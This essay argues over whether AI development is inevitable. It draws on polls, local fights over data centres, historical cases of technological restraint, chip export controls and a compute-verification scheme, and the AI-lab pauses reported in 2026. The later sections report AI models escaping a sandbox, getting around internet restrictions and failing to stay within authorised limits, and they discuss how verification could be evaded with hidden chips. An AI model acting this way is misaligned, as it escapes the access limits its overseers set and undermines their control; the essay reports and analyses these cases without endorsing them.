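Her objection applies to Bender and Hanna, who say that none of this is inevitable but also predict that AI will make people's jobs much worse without replacing them. If the first claim is true, the second is too confident, and the screenwriters' contract is a counterexample to it. But critics can describe such harms as risks instead of certainties and keep most of their argument. A technology that raises the risk of a serious harm from 10% to 30% may well need a law, even though the harm would probably not happen either way.

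### Do critics understate what AI can do?

Some critics reject inevitability partly because they think AI doesn't work. Bender and Hanna call the technology behind chatbots a "parlor trick" that succeeds because people imagine a mind behind the words. In March 2026 Paris called it "a product that barely works".

This was already a poor description of AI when Bender and Hanna were writing in late 2024, and it looks worse now that an open-weight model has produced working attacks on Firefox. A model's text can be useful whether or not there is a mind behind it. Several of their complaints, such as the one about face recognition, do not depend on how good chatbots are. But someone who tells workers to refuse AI because it is useless will lose their trust once they find it useful.

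The democratic argument doesn't depend on this premise. More capable systems affect more people, so the public has more reason to want a say in them. The journalist Garrison Lovely holds both views in his book *Obsolete*, which, according to its subtitle, explains how to stop the industry's race "to replace us". According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), he takes human obsolescence seriously and treats it as a political problem.

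### Competition without the rhetoric

On one view, talk of inevitability merely describes a constraint that already exists. Even if nobody ever called AI inevitable again, a law firm whose rivals used AI to halve their prices would still have to use it or lose clients, and a government would still worry about a rival's army. Bailey and Mansouri concede part of this. They blame global competition for Europe's plans to triple its data-processing capacity, and they call the unfettered spread of AI the most likely outcome. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *The Politics of Inevitability* argues that states with few resources face an even narrower question, namely whose system of AI governance to join.

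The objection is strong for a single company or a small country acting alone, but weaker where people can bind all the competitors at once. The screenwriters negotiated with the major studios as a group, so the agreement put no studio that signed at a disadvantage to another signatory. The agreement does not bind producers elsewhere in the world, and it could become costly if those producers won over audiences with AI scripts.

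Competition also puts much less pressure on some institutions than on others. Detroit's police do not lose customers to another police force if they stop relying on face recognition. When a public body like that says it has no choice about AI, the critics' first step probably describes accurately what it is doing.

### What Americans want, and what they expect

In American polls, most people say AI is moving too fast or needs to slow down, however the question is worded. If talk of inevitability made people give up, the polls should show little demand for slower development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of US adults surveyed that February thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. In an Economist/YouGov poll that May, 71% said AI development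 was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group that wants more regulation, lists an Ipsos poll from March in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down.

The highest figure comes from the most leading question. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and "get it right the first time", even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% chose developing it quickly, even if that led to mistakes. Few people will choose an option that mentions mistakes, and respondents had no option to develop AI both quickly and well. Pew's question offered a middle answer and is the better guide.

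Most Americans also think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% held this view, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Few people seem content to leave the matter to companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

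The best evidence on inevitability itself comes from a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions on AI. Very few respondents thought expert-level or superhuman AI would never be developed, and half expected developers to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. Yet nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so expecting AI did not stop most of them from wanting to control it.

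But they may doubt that they have any influence. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and 55% wanted more control. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% had used AI tools to research topics that interested them, up from 37% a year earlier. This use could reflect resignation, or simply that people find AI useful. People can use AI and still consistently want it to slow down.

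These polls are evidence against the idea that talk of inevitability has made Americans passive. But they don't rule out that even more people would have demanded regulation without it, or that it mainly influences officials, as it did the senators who dismissed a pause while calling for rules.

Congress's actions on AI certainly don't match what Americans tell pollsters they want. In a 2023 poll on Public Citizen's list, 72% of voters favoured slowing AI down. But Congress often ignores majorities. Most Americans have long wanted background checks on all gun sales, and no federal law requires them, although nobody claims background checks are impossible. Lobbying, party conflict and voters who care more about other issues could explain the lack of AI laws just as well as fatalism.

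### Votes on data centres

People have had more success where they can vote on something specific. A data centre needs land, electricity and often water, and local authorities control some of these. Bailey and Mansouri describe a campaign in Chile by the community group Mosacat against a Google data centre that would have used a great deal of scarce water. In 2024 an environmental court partly revoked the project's permit, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design.

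In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to the water and power it would need. The developer then decided to build outside the city limits, with a cooling system that would use much less water. In September, Google withdrew a data centre proposal in Indianapolis shortly before a council vote it was expected to lose.

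Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, estimated that opponents had blocked $18 billion of American data-centre projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of that total was only delayed, and a company that loses in one town can often build in another. Vertesi and colleagues argue that the industry presents such setbacks as obstacles that more investment will overcome. That fits what happened in Tucson, where the vote changed the project's design and location but did not stop it.

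The residents had a real say in where developers build and how much water they use. They were not deciding whether anyone should train more powerful models, and most of their objections were about water, electricity bills and noise. Their successes are therefore evidence against the claim that people can do nothing about the form AI takes, but much weaker evidence about whether it will arrive.

Officials and companies also have more direct ways to keep decisions from the public than calling AI inevitable. In Tucson, local officials signed confidentiality agreements, so residents could not at first find out which company would use the data centre. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to use a budget bill to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1, but in December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice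 Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

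## Which technologies were delayed, restrained or abandoned, and why?

Tucson's council changed where a developer built one data centre, but other decisions have held back a whole technology for months or decades. These cases matter to the debate about AI because a single real exception refutes the claim that technology can never be stopped. Sharpe calls such exceptions "existence proofs". But each one proves only that people stopped that technology in those circumstances. Whether they could stop AI depends on how closely AI resembles that technology.

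People drop most ideas because they don't work or nobody wants them, so not every unbuilt technology is an exception to the claim of inevitability. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* therefore looks for cases where somebody could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas also includes technologies that people neglected because of cost, bureaucratic quarrels or a mistake about the law. He has a longer list of about 160 candidates, many of which he says need much more investigation.

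### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene and urged her supervisor, Paul Berg, to stop the work. Mertz gave up the experiment. But the techniques kept improving, and by October 1973 other researchers had put frog DNA into bacteria, which copied it.

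On 26 July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on some experiments. The pause was narrower than people often assume. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), it covered experiments that gave bacteria a resistance to antibiotics they did not already have, and experiments that joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. For other animal DNA, the biologists only advised scientists not to proceed lightly.

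According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but everybody complied with the pause. Nobody inspected laboratories, so "everybody complied" means only that no breach came to light. The pause ended after seven months, in February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California recommended that research continue under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its rules in July 1976. They required airlocks and showers for the most dangerous experiments, and for some experiments they required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could withhold money from scientists who disobeyed, but it had no such power over private companies.

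Commercial interest soon strained the system. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of two scientists who had signed Berg's letter. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the team learned of the breach on 4 February but kept working with the resulting clones and destroyed them only later. Its rival Genentech legally avoided the rules by building an artificial insulin gene, and came to be seen as the winner of the race. The rules evidently affected how companies made insulin, but did not delay its sale for long.

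*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Asilomar as a precedent for AI because decades of research followed without any documented harm to public health. That record is good evidence that caution did not ruin the science, but much weaker evidence that caution prevented a disaster, since scientists found within a few years that the dangers were minimal.

### Human cloning and genome editing

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Within two weeks President Clinton had barred federal funding for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off too. Nineteen European countries signed a binding treaty against human cloning in January 1998, and many other countries have banned it since. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and the US Congress never passed a ban.

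No claim to have cloned a child has been verified. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious sect, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never allowed an independent test. To prevent human cloning, governments have relied mainly on licensing fertility clinics and on the ability of genetic tests to expose a clone. Cloning was also very inefficient. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and Chinese scientists who announced two cloned monkeys in 2018 had transferred 79 embryos to produce them. Few parents would accept those odds, so people gave up little by forgoing human cloning.

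Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants can inherit, has more obvious uses, such as preventing inherited disease. Scientists began calling for restraint in 2015, soon after the CRISPR technique made editing much easier. *Trust in Science* notes that they followed the pattern of the 1970s, with informal discussions, then a published appeal, then a conference.

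In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A journalist had found his clinical trial in a public registry shortly before. Chinese guidelines already forbade such work, but he had used forged ethics papers, and several foreign scientists who knew of his plans did not report him publicly. A third edited child was born in 2019. That December a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime.

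He Jiankui showed that one determined scientist could break the rule, but no rush to copy him followed. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* still counted him as the only person to have done it. But investors have since become interested. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos. It promised not to use the technique in pregnancies until it had shown that it was safe.

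### Nuclear weapons

At a press conference on 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There were four at the time, and there are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons, so most of the countries that could have built them did not.

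Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so his forecast was a warning about what would happen "unless we are successful". That August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all but underground tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1970. The five powers that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 promised to work towards disarmament, and the other members promised not to acquire them. The IAEA checks compliance by counting nuclear material and inspecting plants, and earthquake sensors can detect most underground explosions.

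Governments held back from nuclear weapons for several reasons. Sweden decided that a bomb would cost too much and make the country less safe. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes, but it also protected many allies with its own nuclear weapons, so those allies did not give up nuclear deterrence entirely. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned.

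The system also had gaps. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold bomb-making technology to several governments. The treaty did little to restrain the countries that already had weapons, and the world's stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000 warheads.

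An earlier, more ambitious plan had failed. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) repeats a warning that rivals are unlikely to find a plan fair if it locks in one country's advantage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also locked in an advantage, but most countries accepted it in return for help with civilian nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours would also forgo nuclear weapons.

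### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States then destroyed its stockpile. His advisers thought the weapons were unpredictable and hardly needed by a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that American research might help poorer countries build their own, since germ weapons were cheap. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, took effect in 1975. It banned developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons but did not provide for inspections.

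The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then built an organisation called Biopreparat that developed biological weapons under cover of civilian medical research. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

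The Soviet Union's cheating is the best evidence for people who say that a ban only restrains the honest. It continued on a large scale for almost two decades, and other countries could not prove it. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, which inspections might have disproved. Governments tried to add an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats.

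The ban still had some effect. Nearly every country has joined it, none openly claims a right to the weapons, and the United States never resumed its programme. It did not need to match the Soviet programme because it could deter an attack in other ways. A country that expected a rival's secret AI project to give it a decisive advantage might be unwilling to take the risk of holding back.

### Supersonic passenger aircraft

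In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would build a supersonic airliner better than "that being built in any other country". Britain and France had agreed to build Concorde the previous year, and the Soviet Union was developing the Tupolev Tu-144. Twenty-six airlines eventually reserved 122 of the American aircraft, which Boeing planned to build.

People opposed the supersonic airliner partly because of its noise. In 1964 the government flew jets over Oklahoma City to produce more than 1,200 sonic booms in six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. Environmental groups campaigned against the airliner, and economists doubted it would make money. Supporters warned that foreign competitors would take the market, but Congress ended the funding in March 1971, after spending about $1 billion. In 1973 regulators banned civilian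 supersonic flight over American land. Regulators had little trouble enforcing the ban, because people on the ground can hear a supersonic aircraft pass over.

Other countries did build supersonic airliners, as the supporters had predicted. But the Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months, and Concorde, of which just 14 entered airline service, never recovered its development cost and retired in 2003. The United States lost very little by staying out, so the supporters' correct prediction that someone else would build one was a poor reason to build.

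The restraint may not last. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land, a few months after the American company Boom broke the sound barrier with a small test aircraft.

### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies were developing portable lasers that could permanently blind soldiers at long range. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned against them, with support from Sweden. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The US Defense Department, which had initially opposed a ban, cancelled a laser rifle programme the same month. The protocol took effect in 1998, and more than 100 countries have joined.

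The ban on blinding lasers was a rare ban on a weapon that armies had developed but not yet widely used. Governments gave up a fairly cheap weapon, but their soldiers could still shoot the enemy. The protocol has no inspectors, so compliance depends on military lawyers and on hospitals, which would notice many soldiers with the same eye injuries. China had already offered a blinding laser for export in 1995, and the protocol still allows armies to use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, or that blind them by accident while disabling equipment.

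### Where more money was at stake

None of these cases except recombinant DNA involved large profits that were soon within reach. AI Impacts chose three cases with more at stake:

- **Geoengineering.** Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could slow or reverse global warming. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Most climate scientists oppose the research, and campaigners have stopped individual experiments.
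- **Nuclear power.** Some countries banned it or regulated it so heavily that few companies would build it.
- **Vaccine challenge trials.** Researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nobody ran one until ordinary trials had already led to the approval of several vaccines.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains why trials like these are rare. A committee that approves a trial takes the blame if a volunteer dies, but nobody holds it responsible for the people who die while waiting for a vaccine. The article also describes how restraint can sustain itself. Critics oppose geoengineering experiments because nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, but nobody can show that without experiments. In nuclear power, building fewer reactors meant learning less about how to build them cheaply.

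These figures are very rough. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the cost of forgoing nuclear power at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, while the article on valuable technologies gives tens of billions for some countries. AI Impacts says it is most unsure who would have received the money. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone, so no company can charge for it.

A taboo can also depend on very few people. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

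| Technology | Outcome | Main causes | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain recombinant DNA experiments | Delayed, then restricted | Scientific norm, then funding rules | Seven months; rules loosened from late 1978 |
| Human reproductive cloning | Abandoned, apart from unproven claims | Norm, law, little demand | Since 1997 |
| Heritable genome editing | Restricted | Norm and law | Since 2015, with three known births |
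| Nuclear weapons | Restricted to nine countries | Treaty, alliances, pressure, cost | Since 1970 |
| Biological weapons | Abandoned openly, continued secretly by some | Treaty, norm, doubtful military value | Since 1969 in the United States |
| Supersonic airliners | Abandoned | Cost, noise law, weak demand | 1971 in the United States; 2003 worldwide |
| Blinding lasers | Abandoned before wide use | Treaty and norm | Since 1995 |
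| Geoengineering | Delayed | Norm among scientists, campaigns | Since 1974 |
| Nuclear power | Restricted in some countries | Law, cost, public opposition | Since the 1960s at the earliest |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Restricted | Ethical norm, review boards | Since 1974 |

Maas also cites a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed and nobody built. It would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He adds that English inventors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them. But some of his cases are doubtful. He says early electric cars declined because people preferred petrol cars as more masculine, but the electric cars also had heavy batteries and a short range. He also cites a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, but historians have shown that the shoguns regulated guns rather than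 banning them, and that farmers kept many for hunting.

Maas argues that we underestimate restraint because an abandoned technology usually ends up as a footnote, while everybody remembers the weapons that countries built. This is a fair objection to Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous inventions, which could include only inventions that somebody had made. But a list of restrained technologies has the opposite flaw, because it leaves out the failed attempts to stop a technology. We can't work out from either list how often such attempts succeed, since we would need to count both the successes and the failures.

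### Testing the conditions against AI

Restraint lasted longest where the people holding back had little to gain from the technology or could get what they wanted another way. It was also easier when few people could do the work, others could detect violations, and the technology was hard to copy. AI meets only some of these conditions.

**Commercial value.** This factor is the least favorable to restraining AI. Maas observes that countries and companies have found it easier to drop projects when the reward was distant and uncertain and there was nothing to sell in the meantime. AI companies can sell each new model while they work on the next. Recombinant DNA is the closest parallel among the six cases, and scientists paused it for only seven months, before there were any products to sell. Superintelligence, however, is still only a promise. Jeffrey Heninger, the researcher behind the AI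 Impacts case studies, points out that politicians cannot easily tell AI companies' promises from the hype around other technologies, and so may not find them irresistible.

**Number of developers.** Berg could reach most of the relevant scientists with one letter. Far more people work on AI, but only a few companies can train the most capable models, and at several stages of the chip supply chain only one or a few firms can do the most advanced work. Development of the most capable models is therefore easier to restrict than everyday use of AI.

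Expert support matters too. Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that concern about recombinant DNA had stronger backing from leading scientists than concern about AI had in 2015. The gap has since narrowed, because Hinton and Bengio now lead calls for restraint on AI. But experts can change their minds, as James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, did when he signed Berg's letter and soon turned against it.

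Technologies are easier to restrain when violations are visible. A sonic boom is obvious, but a germ-weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. AI falls between the two. Large data centres are hard to hide, but AI Impacts notes that outsiders may struggle to tell whether one is training a dangerous model or updating a search engine. Proposals such as *The Closing Window* (2026) would therefore put large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres.

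**Ease of copying.** A country that steals the design of a nuclear bomb still has to produce the uranium or plutonium, whereas somebody who steals a model's weights needs only computers to run the model. Heninger concludes that it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop it from spreading. Nuclear weapons are only partial evidence for this, since nobody prevented their invention. The ease of copying AI models is a reason to impose limits before a developer trains a dangerous one, because later limits might come too late.

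AI may also leave less room for failure, so restraint that worked tolerably well for nuclear weapons could still fail for AI. Two nuclear power stations produce about twice as much waste as one, so a rule that prevents most stations from being built prevents most of the harm. But if a single superintelligent system could endanger everyone, stopping most developers would not be enough. Suppose 40 countries could have built nuclear weapons and 31 did not, a success rate of about 78%. If six AI developers decided independently and each held back with that probability, the chance that all six would hold back is about 22%.

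### Were the technologies worth having?

Sceptics reply that people gave up only technologies they could do without. The founders of Mechanize proposed this as a rule, arguing that restraint fails when a technology offers quick, overwhelming advantages and has no good substitute. Many of these cases fit the rule. Soldiers without blinding lasers still have rifles, passengers without Concorde still have ordinary jets, and Nixon kept thousands of nuclear weapons when he gave up germ weapons. Commercial rewards probably also explain why the pause on recombinant DNA came under strain so quickly.

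Maas has a good partial answer to the objection that abandoned technologies never had much promise and that people would have raced for them otherwise. This is easy to assume in hindsight. In 1963 Kennedy and the airlines expected supersonic travel to be the future. Soviet leaders thought biological weapons were worth an enormous secret programme. Whether a technology is profitable also depends partly on the rules. The ban on overland supersonic flight took away many of Concorde's best routes, and AI Impacts claims that safety regulation made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build, although other researchers attribute less of the increase to regulation.

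However, the sceptics are right that none of the ten cases in the table passes the hardest test. To pass, a technology must have had great commercial and military value and no substitute, and several rivals must have been able to build it but all given it up for decades. Nuclear weapons come closest, but nine countries have them and many others rely on an ally's.

People who want to slow AI may not need such a case. Heninger argues that a long halt would not require the worldwide police state that some critics predict. In his view, ordinary regulation could make a field unprofitable. Investors and talented people would then leave, slowing progress further, while the rest of the economy carried on. He acknowledges that this takes a concerted effort and that most of his evidence is for pauses of about 50 years, though that would be more than enough for someone who wants ten more years of safety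 research.

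## Can the development of advanced AI be slowed?

The most capable AI models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make those chips or the machines that produce them. Governments could therefore limit training by controlling the supply of chips, even though a training run is harder to detect than a supersonic flight.

### A supply chain with few suppliers

Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes its most advanced ones. TSMC prints the smallest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. If the governments of these countries acted together, they could limit how many advanced AI chips are made and who gets them.

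They have already used this power against China. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine there, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, says democracies hold a "substantial lead in compute", which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier models.

The chip controls have gaps. The United States has let Nvidia sell some H200 processors to China under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chhabra (2025), a former White House technology official, told the Senate that Chinese companies use distillation to make up for their shortage of compute. China is also trying to build its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a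 working chip. ASML took nearly two decades to get from that stage to mass production, though a country that copies an existing design may be faster. Amodei's estimate that chip controls could delay autocracies by a few years looks reasonable on this evidence.

Export controls on AI chips slow development only in the countries that cannot buy them. To slow AI as a whole, governments would have to limit their own developers too, and each would want proof that the others were doing the same.

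### How inspectors could check a limit

Suppose several governments agreed on a maximum amount of compute for any training run. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether developers were obeying. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) His scheme works as follows:

1. Software built into each AI chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights that the chip is holding. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights, but nobody could produce the same one from different weights.
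2. The developer keeps a record of every large training run, including its data, its settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints. The developer has to show which training run each one came from.
4. Inspectors repeat short stretches of that run to confirm that the record is genuine, then work out how much compute the whole run used.
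5. Governments register chips as they leave the factory and track their owners, so that nobody can collect a large number that inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a developer uses a fraction f of its chips for a forbidden run, and each of those chips holds a fingerprint that the developer can't explain, a random sample of n chips catches at least one with probability

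1 − (1 − f)^n

If the forbidden run uses 5% of the chips, inspectors who sample 60 chips have about a 95% chance of catching it. If it uses 1%, they need to sample about 300 for the same chance, which is still manageable in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

Parts of this scheme still need research. A government with physical possession of a chip might find a way to alter its software, so the chips would have to resist tampering. Repeating a stretch of training exactly is also difficult, because small differences in rounding between chips add up. And developers would want to be sure that inspectors could not steal their trade secrets.

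The simplest way to cheat would be to use unregistered chips. At about 10^22 FLOP per chip per year, a run the size of Grok 4's would take roughly 50,000 chips running for a year. The research firm TechInsights estimates that Nvidia shipped about 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023, so a country could have hidden enough for such a run by diverting little more than 1% of that year's sales. A register that starts on the day of the agreement would also miss any chips stockpiled earlier.

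The cheat would still have to run the chips somewhere. Running and cooling 50,000 of them would take around 70 megawatts, and a site that size needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Splitting the chips between ten smaller sites would hide them better but slow the training. More efficient training is a bigger problem. If efficiency tripled each year, the same run would need fewer than 2,000 chips after three years.

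A limit on training compute also misses some improvements. DeepSeek turned V3 into the much stronger R1 with relatively little extra compute, and distillation can also take little compute. Governments could limit capabilities instead, but they would need an agreed way to measure them. In November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested basing safety thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

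Verification is still useful despite these weaknesses. A developer who has to smuggle chips, spread them across different sites and hide their electricity use will train models more slowly than one who can work openly. A well-run verification system could plausibly work for several years, which is a long time in AI, but it would need constant tightening and probably would not last for decades.

### Companies that paused in 2026

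No government imposed such a limit in 2026, but several companies slowed down voluntarily. Anthropic, however, had promised since 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models, and in February 2026 it dropped that promise. It said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This supports the claim that competition weakens good intentions, because the new condition lets a company continue in a close race, which is the situation that makes stopping valuable.

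By June Anthropic's message had changed. Its *When AI builds itself* warned that recursive self-improvement might come sooner than most institutions were ready for, but said that it "is not inevitable". It also said that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes this passage with some suspicion. Scientific American reported that Anthropic planned to spend the following months bringing together governments, researchers and rival companies to see whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

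The employees of AI companies who signed the July statement "Pacing the Frontier" appealed to the US government, which suggests they did not expect their employers to slow down on their own.

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI suspended frontier training work in August and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where it was supposed to stay. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. At a staff meeting soon afterwards, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be hard to reach.

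During training later in September, an OpenAI agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) treats this as one of the clearest recent cases of a company slowing down because it could not trust a model's behaviour. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, it was still unclear at the start of December whether OpenAI had ended the September pause.

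Anthropic said in August that it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. It took a larger step in November, postponing the pretraining of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. The company also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that AI was speeding up the company's research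 enough to cross a danger threshold in its own policy.

### What rivals did in the meantime

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Constantin reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. Anthropic also kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for slower development, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports.

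If the leading developer pauses while its rivals continue at their usual speed, the best model in the world will be delayed by the length of the pause or the length of the developer's lead, whichever is shorter. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A leader that stopped alone for a year would therefore delay the frontier by only a few months. If every American developer stopped for that year, the delay could be six to twelve months. A pause by a company in second place delays the frontier only if its rivals slow down too, and there is little sign in Google's releases that they did.

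Outsiders also cannot check most of these pauses. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic did tell prospective investors in its October share prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. A company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus, so a delay probably did happen, though Anthropic was the only source for its length.

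The pauses refute the claim that a frontier developer cannot choose to slow down. OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had given up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. But these are the companies' own estimates, and both kept earning money from existing products. OpenAI's pauses also resemble a factory closing a production line after an accident, which most companies will do even if they are unwilling to give up a profitable product. Anthropic's delay is a slightly better test because no accident forced it. Six weeks is still too short to show what a company would do if a pause began to drive away customers, staff and investors.

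### How far Amodei has moved since January

In January 2026 Amodei called stopping AI, "or even substantially slowing" it, untenable. By June he wanted binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before anyone can fly them, and said tougher measures might become necessary. He did not ask for a slower pace until September.

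Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

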